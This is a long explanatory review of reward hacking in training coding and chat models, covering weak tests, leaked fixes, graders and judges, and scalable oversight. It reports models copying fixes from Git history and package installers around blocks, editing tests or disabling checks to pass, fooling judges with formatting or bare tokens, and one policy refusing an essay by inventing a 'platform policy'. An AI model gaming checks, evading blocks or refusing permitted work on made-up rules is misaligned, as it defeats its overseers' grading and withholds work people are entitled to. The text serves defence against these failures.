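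In July 2026, Zhang measured how using only a few tests per problem as the reward affects training, and fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python problems from a public collection called MBPP. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and five rewarded it for passing a newer set of about 105 per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then tested the trained models on 292 new problems, scored with the larger kind of test suite.

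The thin tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but made almost no difference to what the models learned. On new problems, the runs with stronger tests finished 0.2 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.7. That excludes a loss of 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set in advance. Two other models of similar size gave similar results. Doubling the training of those two to 800 steps did not increase the share of passes that were rewarded errors, though for Llama-3.2-1B a rise of about four points could easily have gone undetected. For the first model, the gap was wider, at 1.6 points, on new problems whose original tests had passed at least one program that the stronger tests rejected, but for the second model the effect was in the opposite direction.

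In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues got a very different result with 1,000 train puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest 250, the small model GPT-5 nano found a real rule 3% of the time and listed trains instead on another 74%, so a checker that looked only at the labels would have passed it on about 77%. The full GPT-5 used this trick on four of the 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini never used it when set to reason briefly, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Older models such as GPT-4o, which presumably had no training against automatic checkers, never used it. Neither did two of the three Olmo models that had such training, so the training doesn't always lead models to use the trick.

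To test what caused the hacking, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps with different checkers. The first copy earned reward whenever its answer labelled the trains correctly. The second earned reward only if its rule still worked after the trains were renamed. Halfway through training, the first copy's score on renamed trains levelled off while its reward kept climbing, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. No gap opened for the second copy. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but only the checker differed, so it is good evidence that the weak checker caused the hacking.

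*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two coexisting accounts in the research, one in which training tolerates a grader's false positives and one in which it amplifies them. These two experiments suggest when each applies. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so rewarding it on one makes it more likely on all the others. The bugs in Zhang's study shared no such trick. On the problem with the most bugs, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

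The usual remedy is to add tests that the model can't see. If the grader draws n at random between 1 and 1,000, the five-row table fails almost at once. The program that counts one prime too many is harder to catch because it errs only when n is one of the 168 primes in that range. One random test exposes it 17% of the time, ten expose it 84% of the time, and twenty 97%. A table with 1,000 rows still passes every test, so the developers need to draw n from a wider range to catch it. A program that crashes at n = 0 also passes unless they deliberately test that edge case.

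Changing public tests can serve the same purpose. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, rely on official test suites that anyone can download. The graders therefore also run altered versions whose expected outputs the agent has never seen, such as tests for the Ethereum blockchain with different account balances.

Generated tests need correct expected answers, which can also be wrong. For its model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba's Qwen team had models write candidate tests and kept those on which a majority of independently written solutions agreed, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Voting removes one-off mistakes but not shared ones, and Zhang found that three unrelated small models often made the same errors. If most of the solutions counted primes up to and including n instead of only those below n, their wrong answers would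 become the expected ones and correct programs would fail.

### Answers within the model's reach

Hidden tests can't stop a model from copying a correct program. To make many coding tasks, developers take a real software project, pick a bug that someone has already fixed, return the project to its state before the fix, and use its own tests as the grader. But the fix may survive in the records of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and it is usually on GitHub too. In early training for *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on mixed tasks, models took fixes from Git records and copied missing code from leftover build files. The researchers then deleted the revealing Git history, the build files and every spare copy of the project.

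The Qwen team began with similar precautions, removing each project's GitHub links, branches and version tags. Later in training, the agents started to reconnect projects to GitHub, download fresh copies, or fetch the fix with general web tools such as curl. Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team left it on but blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a network tool, and told the agent which action was prohibited. After reading attempts by hand, the team concluded that lookups of the fix had effectively stopped. With the blocker in place, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team attributes to a new ability to work on long problems.

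A rule like this leaves other routes open. In an evaluation by CAISI, OpenAI's o3 used an ordinary package installer, which needs no repository address, to download the newest version of a library and read the repaired code. Blocking lookups may still have a lasting benefit if it starts early in training. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained another coding agent with lookups intercepted throughout. When the restriction was later lifted, the agent's score fell slightly, and the paper suggests that the agent may never have learned to exploit lookups well.

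Cutting off the network makes copying less successful but hardly less common. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open-weight models on bug fixes in nine programming languages, after clearing later changes from the Git records. These are the results for GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Condition | Tried to obtain the solution | Passed with its help | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
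| Network on | 84.7% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| Network off | 83.3% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| Network off, told to work independently | 9.4% | 2.9% | 75.0% |

With the network off, the model could still reconstruct fixes from memory, and no sandbox can prevent that. The instruction to work independently sharply reduced the attempts in all three models. The figures come from a panel of AI judges, which agreed with human reviewers on about 88% of attempts. Such an instruction is easy to add, but METR found that o3 hacked as often when told not to cheat, which suggests that developers can't rely on it.

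Some models search for an existing solution even when none is available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after blocking network access and removing every later change. On one task, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project as it stood before the fix, and that the project's records might still contain the fix. It searched those records for deleted changes, tried the network, and then searched the whole file system for another copy of the code. Most of the other models searched in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, apart from inspecting installed packages on a task that required it. But Cursor's audit had found that a version of the same model copied most of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, so a model that doesn't cheat in one setting may still cheat in another.

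Gui believes that models learn to search for answers when their training environments leak them. The study did not compare training methods, but the explanation is plausible. The habit would be hard to unlearn if developers only removed the leaks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later study by the Qwen team, agents searched project histories in 21% of attempts even after the team had removed the later changes. Those attempts passed 57% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so agents had little incentive in training to stop searching.

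Correct code for the prime counter is widely available. SymPy, a free mathematics library, has a function that counts primes, so a one-line program that calls it would pass any test, hidden or not. Whether this is cheating depends on what the developers want, and they have to tell the model. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, recommends stating exactly the rules that the evaluators intend to enforce. On one of its cybersecurity tests, CAISI had forbidden models to look up any details about a software flaw. It now lets them read the program's source code, as a human researcher would, but not published instructions for exploiting the flaw.

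### Graders that trust the submission

If the tests run in the model's own sandbox, the model may be able to change them. The simplest remedy is to restore the original test files before scoring. CAISI found several models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits had no effect because the benchmark resets the tests. Restoring the tests doesn't protect checks inside the program under repair. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, it disabled the check instead and passed.

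A more thorough approach treats everything the model submits as potentially hostile. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* rebuild the program from its source code and discard any finished version the agent left behind. They run it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward, and they shut down the agent's remaining processes before computing the score. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training system for coding agents, controls network access through a separate process that the agent can't modify and hides the project's history while the agent works.

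In the prime-counting task, these measures stop a program from overwriting the tests or reading the stored answers. If the grader accepts only plain text and does the comparison itself, they also stop a program from passing by returning an object designed to equal any number. They don't stop a program from using the five-row table, because that doesn't require tampering with the grader.

The comparison can still be too loose. If the grader searches the program's output for the expected number, a program that prints every number from 0 to 1,000 passes all five tests, because its output includes 4, 8, 15, 25 and 168. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* warns of code graders that accept printed output as evidence of a working function. Requiring the output to be a single whole number prevents this, but it also rejects the correct answer "168 primes".

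A check on the final outcome can have the same weakness. On CVE-Bench, agents must attack a server through a specified flaw, and the grader checks for an effect such as the server going down. Several models overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the specified flaw. CAISI found that at least 4.8% of its recorded attempts succeeded this way, compared with 0.3% or less for each type of cheating it found on two other benchmarks.

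Developers can look for such gaps before a model finds them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* proposes fuzzing the grader: feeding it many automatically generated submissions, including ones known to be wrong, and checking which it accepts. *Multi-step SWE* describes attacking its own graders with submissions written to earn reward without doing the work. Either method would probably find the program that prints every number, but neither can rule out untried tricks.

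### Broken tasks

Suppose someone typed 169 instead of 168 as the expected answer for 1,000. A correct program would fail, and a five-row table containing the wrong number would pass. Hiding the tests or moving them to another machine wouldn't help, because the expected answer would still be wrong.

A task that can't be solved honestly does no harm as long as every attempt fails, because the model learns nothing from it. But the first hack to succeed gets the largest possible advantage, because no honest attempt succeeds alongside it. Developers therefore have good reason to check that a task is solvable before they train on it.

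The basic check is to run a known solution. The Qwen team requires the tests to fail on the original faulty code and pass once the official fix is in place. This check would catch the 169, but it doesn't show that a model could work out what the tests require. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of instructions that are only a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion, and of tests that require the same spelling mistake as the original code.

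To find such cases, the team built an AI judge that explores the environment and compares the instructions with the tests. Against human labels, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was over 90% for judging whether the instructions were clear, but at most 81% for judging whether the tests matched them. Flawed tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved, so a task with no successes may be broken rather than difficult. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes using AI judges to investigate tasks on which every attempt failed.

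No filter finds every broken task, so it also makes sense to reward a model for reporting one. The reward has to depend on whether the report is true, because if every report earned 1, the model would do best to report every task. Suppose only true reports earn 1, and the model thinks there is a 10% chance that a task is broken. Reporting is then worth 0.10 on average. If honest work passes 30% of the time on sound tasks, trying is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the model tries. If honest work passes only 5% of the time, trying is worth 0.045, and the model does better to report a fault that probably isn't there. A penalty of 0.1 for false reports lowers the value of reporting to 0.01, which is less than the value of trying.

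Developers need tasks they know to be broken, which they can make by corrupting sound ones. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicts the description. In one task, the description says to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test passes only if the function rejects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The study records separately whether the agent cheats, whether it reports the conflict and whether it claims that all tests passed, and a training grader could score the same three things. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand such a task to a person. Both studies changed what already trained models were told or allowed to do, so they don't show how well a reward for reporting would work in training.

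### Grading the route

A model may pass the tests by looking up information it isn't allowed to use, so the Qwen team added a monitor that examines every command, file and network request in an attempt. When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, such as a search for the original fix, it reduces the reward. An AI reviewer regularly reads new attempts for tricks the monitor doesn't detect, and the team adds them to the patterns it checks for.

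Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed 28.6% of attempts using a flagged shortcut and 40.2% without one. The model trained with the monitor passed 0.6% using a flagged shortcut and 60.5% without one. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, even though the model solved many more problems without a flagged shortcut. But the same monitor both set the penalties and measured the result. If the model had learned to hide some shortcuts from the monitor, those attempts would be counted as passes without a shortcut, so the true improvement could be smaller.

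CAISI recommends the same principle for evaluations. If models often break a rule, an additional AI judge should mark those attempts as failures, because otherwise models gain by ignoring the rules. The Beam model's developers did this in training, with a judge that inspected code that passed the tests and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero.

A judge that reads code would recognise the five-row table even with only the original five tests. It might miss a polynomial fitted through the same five points, which stores the same answers but looks like mathematics. GPT-5 did something similar with the trains when it wrote its list as a logical rule. Hidden tests would expose the polynomial, so the two remedies work best together.

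### The price of stricter graders

Stricter graders reject more good work. If each test wrongly fails a correct program once in a thousand runs, three tests reject 0.3% of correct programs and 105 tests reject about 10%. Of 2,821 programs that passed the thin tests but failed the stronger ones, Zhang confirmed only 48% as wrong using human-approved rules. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The stronger tests also replaced the original ones, and 1.4% of the programs they rewarded would have failed the originals. Keeping both sets would have rejected those programs, but might also have wrongly rejected more correct ones.

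A judge that reads code also produces false negatives. Many good programs store a list of small primes to save time, and a judge trained to flag stored answers may penalise them.

Grading also takes longer, because the grader may have to rebuild a program, run a hundred tests instead of three and consult a second model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that an extra judge needs memory and computing time throughout training. The extra time may matter less for long tasks, because the agent's own work takes most of the time. Du and colleagues found that checking added little time on average in their system, although a few checks took very long.

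The loss of realism is harder to measure. Programmers look things up, install packages and read a project's history, and any of these can lead an agent to a stored answer. An agent trained offline has fewer chances to cheat, but it gets no practice finding and using online documentation. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. The Qwen team kept the network on in training and accepted the risk of new lookups of answers.

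## How are model judges and learned reward models gamed, and how are they improved?

Developers use reward models and AI judges to grade work that a test suite can't check, such as an apology to a customer or an explanation of a diagnosis. A reward model learns its scoring rule from training data, so developers can't read through the rule for gaps as they can with a test.

### How a reward model comes to favour lists

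Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response to a prompt x gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big)}$$

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and make it output a single number as the score for a response. The predicted probability that a person will choose one response over another depends on how far its score leads the other's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers adjust the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all the comparisons.

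The comparisons record which response people chose, but not why. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that many scoring rules can explain the same choices, so a surface feature can look just like real quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, people chose that one 65.5% of the time. A reward model given only the formatting would best fit those choices by adding ln(0.655/0.345), about 0.64, to the score of every response with a list. People may have chosen those responses because they contained more information, but a policy could gain the same 0.64 by adding bullet points to a bad answer.

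To separate such features from quality, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. Lists caused little of this disagreement, since people liked them about as much as the reward models did, but the models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. In the training data, people had chosen the response with jargon only 54.4% of the time, and training turned this slight lean into a strong preference.

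AI judges have similar biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three that had themselves been trained on human approval. These judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the goblin case mentioned earlier. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which did not seem alarming at the time.

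Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher.

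That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those episodes, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also reused model outputs as example answers for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and other creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to avoid mentioning goblins.

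OpenAI infers the spread from the parallel rise, not from a comparison run without the reward, but the evidence fits together well. The tic was unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word "goblin". If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread in the same way without such an easily searched marker.

### Grading by rubric

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of smaller ones. Each criterion k has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is

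$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric for a question about treating a minor burn might assign a weight of 5 to advice to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 to recommending ice. An answer that gives the full cooling advice but doesn't mention a doctor scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7, with the 2 points earned for not recommending ice. An answer that says only "cool the burn with water" should score 0.2, but a careless judge will also give it 0.7.

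In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured how much a policy gains from a judge's careless verdicts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 in four runs, using either medical or science questions and either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics to provide the reference score.

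The researchers then calculated an *exploitation rate* every 25 training steps. This is the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
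|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. It would have been hard to predict from that rate that most of the credit the policy later gained would be wrong. The weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 points for both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

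The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

An AI classifier sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement, like the burn advice that left out the 20 minutes. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same, so a stronger judge seems to have the same weaknesses and show them less often.

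The panel may be wrong in some of the cases it counted against the strong judge. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The harm done by the weak judge is better established because it also appeared on HealthBench, although each of the four runs happened only once.

Because a panel is expensive, the researchers also tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the weak judge's score gave no indication that training should stop.

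### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The judges working without rubrics had instructions to count false claims and mark down padding, so the result partly reflects how little the rubrics discouraged either.

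About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer can mislead. The finer rubrics many developers hope for depend on that foresight. Splitting the burn criterion in two should catch the answer that omits the 20 minutes, and more penalties would discourage padding, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested neither change.

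Penalizing one flaw can also create others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. Long answers and confident answers both tend to score well, so when a policy can no longer gain from length, training pushes it more toward sounding confident.

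The researchers prove that developers can't use any score on a fixed set of responses to distinguish a successful correction from this kind of substitution, even if they know the true quality of each response. Developers have to examine what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward, and track features they weren't trying to change. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it worked.

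### Judges that have the right answer

A judge that has a reference answer should only have to compare two texts. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes how this went wrong by accident. Su was testing combinations of rewards for another project, using four small models and 16 training runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered questions from the public HotpotQA collection. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, and the model earned a reward of 1 if GPT-4o marked its answer correct and 0 otherwise.

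In only one run, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose sharply after about 400 uneventful steps. Over a few hundred more steps, it went from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA.

Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% matched the reference, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Su does not explain why the judged figure is so far below the 95% on the training curve, but even 31.3% is nearly five times the share that matched. Grading the same answers five times gave scores between 32% and 34%, so the judge was making the same mistakes each time.

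The model had started to write headings, bold text, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that formatting alone can sway the judge, though Su doesn't report checking that GPT-4o left the content unchanged. Reformatting the hacking model's HotpotQA answers lowered their score by 4 points, as one would expect if the model had already found the style that worked best. But reformatting its SimpleQA answers raised their score by 10 points, which fits that explanation less well. When Su used a different model for the rewriting, the SimpleQA score fell only slightly.

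Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the old one led to hacking in only one of its 12 runs.

Some judges accept replies that contain no answer, even when they are given a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a training run in which the model's replies collapsed into phrases such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct. They tried ten such replies on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon up to 35% of the time, depending on the questions. Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot, perhaps because a judge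 that sees the question may start to solve it.

The researchers' main remedy was to train judges on 160,000 ordinary grading examples plus 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled incorrect. These judges accepted almost none of the ten replies, even though none of the ten were in the new examples. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar gain during reinforcement learning, where hardening a mathematics judge cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. With the original judge, the policy had produced gibberish and then empty answers. With the hardened judge, the few false positives were coherent solutions with a wrong step, which a human reviewer would also find harder to spot.

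### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges that write out their reasoning usually do better on fixed test sets. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also do better when used to train other models. The researchers trained smaller judges on scores from 0 to 9 given by a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the smaller judges scored a response immediately, while others reasoned first and had also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train small policies.

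Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to game it. The judge's score climbed towards 9 while the reference score fell, and increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed this. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, the reference score rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When asked for 350 words on the habits that make a person successful, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy in all of them. The reference judge kept accepting these responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy. On the creative-writing part of the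 Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the trained model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The policy had therefore also hacked the reference score. The reasoning judges had probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same tricks worked on both. Consistent with this, policies trained by judges that had not learned from that reasoning got high scores only from their own judges.

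A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict whether the policy would hack it. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, using rubrics written by the reference judge, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge. The best reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet the policy still hacked the non-reasoning one. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, and a judge that reasons about every attempt can use as much as the policy itself.

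### Why averaging judges leaves shared errors

Developers can also combine several judges or reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, summarise the work of 2023 and 2024 on such ensembles as slowing reward hacking without preventing it. The reason lies in a short calculation. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

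$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges to a panel shrinks the error from their independent mistakes towards zero but doesn't reduce the error they share. A panel of n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. The most accurate judges had more strongly correlated errors, even between judges from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, and its majority vote did worse than its best member.

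Repeated verdicts from one model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of a single Qwen3 model, and that mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent. One source of shared error is that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

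These figures come from ordinary responses. The problem gets worse in training, which favours responses that most of the judges overrate. If the reward is the lowest score instead of the average, a policy has to fool every judge. That should stop it from exploiting a quirk of one reward model, as the goblins may have been, but not from using a fake refusal that works on all of them.

### Fresh labels and deliberate attacks

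Reward models do worst on responses unlike those they were trained on, so developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation (the reward model's score rising while the reference score falls) remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because a policy carried over from a bad round often failed to recover.

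The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. The method also assumes that the labellers can recognise a new hack. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled the fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, each new round would have taught the reward model to prefer them.

Developers can instead train a reward model on bad responses designed to score well. This is fairly simple when the weakness is already known. Bharadwaj and colleagues added features such as jargon or vagueness to responses that people had already rejected, then retrained their reward models on the results. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell considerably for jargon and vagueness, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

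Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for unknown weaknesses. They trained an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacker earns

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses, where λ sets how much a low second score counts. Three leading reward models of the time all had flaws. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. In 79–100% of the sampled attacks, depending on the target, human raters preferred the ordinary response that the target had scored lower.

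The researchers then added about 1,000 of these attacks to the training data as rejected responses and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find attacks that worked. Policies trained on the retrained reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took about three times the usual computing power, and using many more attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

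Like an ensemble, this search misses flaws that both reward models share. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that policies trained with hardened reward models moved less from their starting point and produced responses that an AI judge preferred. The fake refusals are a reason to treat an AI judge's preference as weaker evidence.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity, without changing the reward model. During policy training, the auditor lowers the reward for any response it flags as a likely exploit. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others. Gaming also transferred between tasks, since a policy trained to game coding tasks became more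 flattering without being rewarded for flattery. A policy can still learn to game the auditor, as it can any monitor whose output affects the reward.

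## Can a grader keep up with a model more capable than itself?

One multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, but finding them by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions. When checking is this much easier than doing, a weak grader can supervise a far stronger model. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike claims that checking is also easier than doing in academic research, including AI safety research. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

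Multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are correct, no matter who proposed them or why. Most graders lack this property. The reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment agreed closely with the reference judge on ordinary answers, but still rewarded fake refusals once the model being trained had learned to produce them.

### Where checking is not easier

A specification for a large program usually describes what the program should do and leaves its design open. Covering every feature may take hundreds of tests, and each design has its own edge cases that test writers can't anticipate.

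Research is even harder to grade, for several reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against treating all hard-to-verify tasks as one category. A year-long experiment is slow to check but has a clear result. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that conceptual work is checked mainly by people thinking about it, which is a weak check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some safety research is dangerous to verify directly, because the test would be to build a superintelligent system and see how it behaves.

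Training makes this worse by selecting for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 90 of every 100 errors a model makes are obvious and 10 are subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 82. If training on their verdicts removes most of the obvious errors, so that 90 of every 100 remaining errors are subtle, the same reviewers catch only 18 of every 100. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts this effect for alignment research done by AI agents. It also predicts that the agents' errors will look unlike human mistakes, and that humans won't be able to evaluate some of the agents' arguments.

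### Coding graders that fall behind

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. The team says a training grader must be practical to run on every attempt, capture most of what the user wants, and stay reliable as training pushes the model to exploit its flaws. No existing kind of grader does all three, because test suites capture too little of what the user wants, AI judges are too easy to exploit, and human experts are too slow. The team concludes that no fixed grader stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders.

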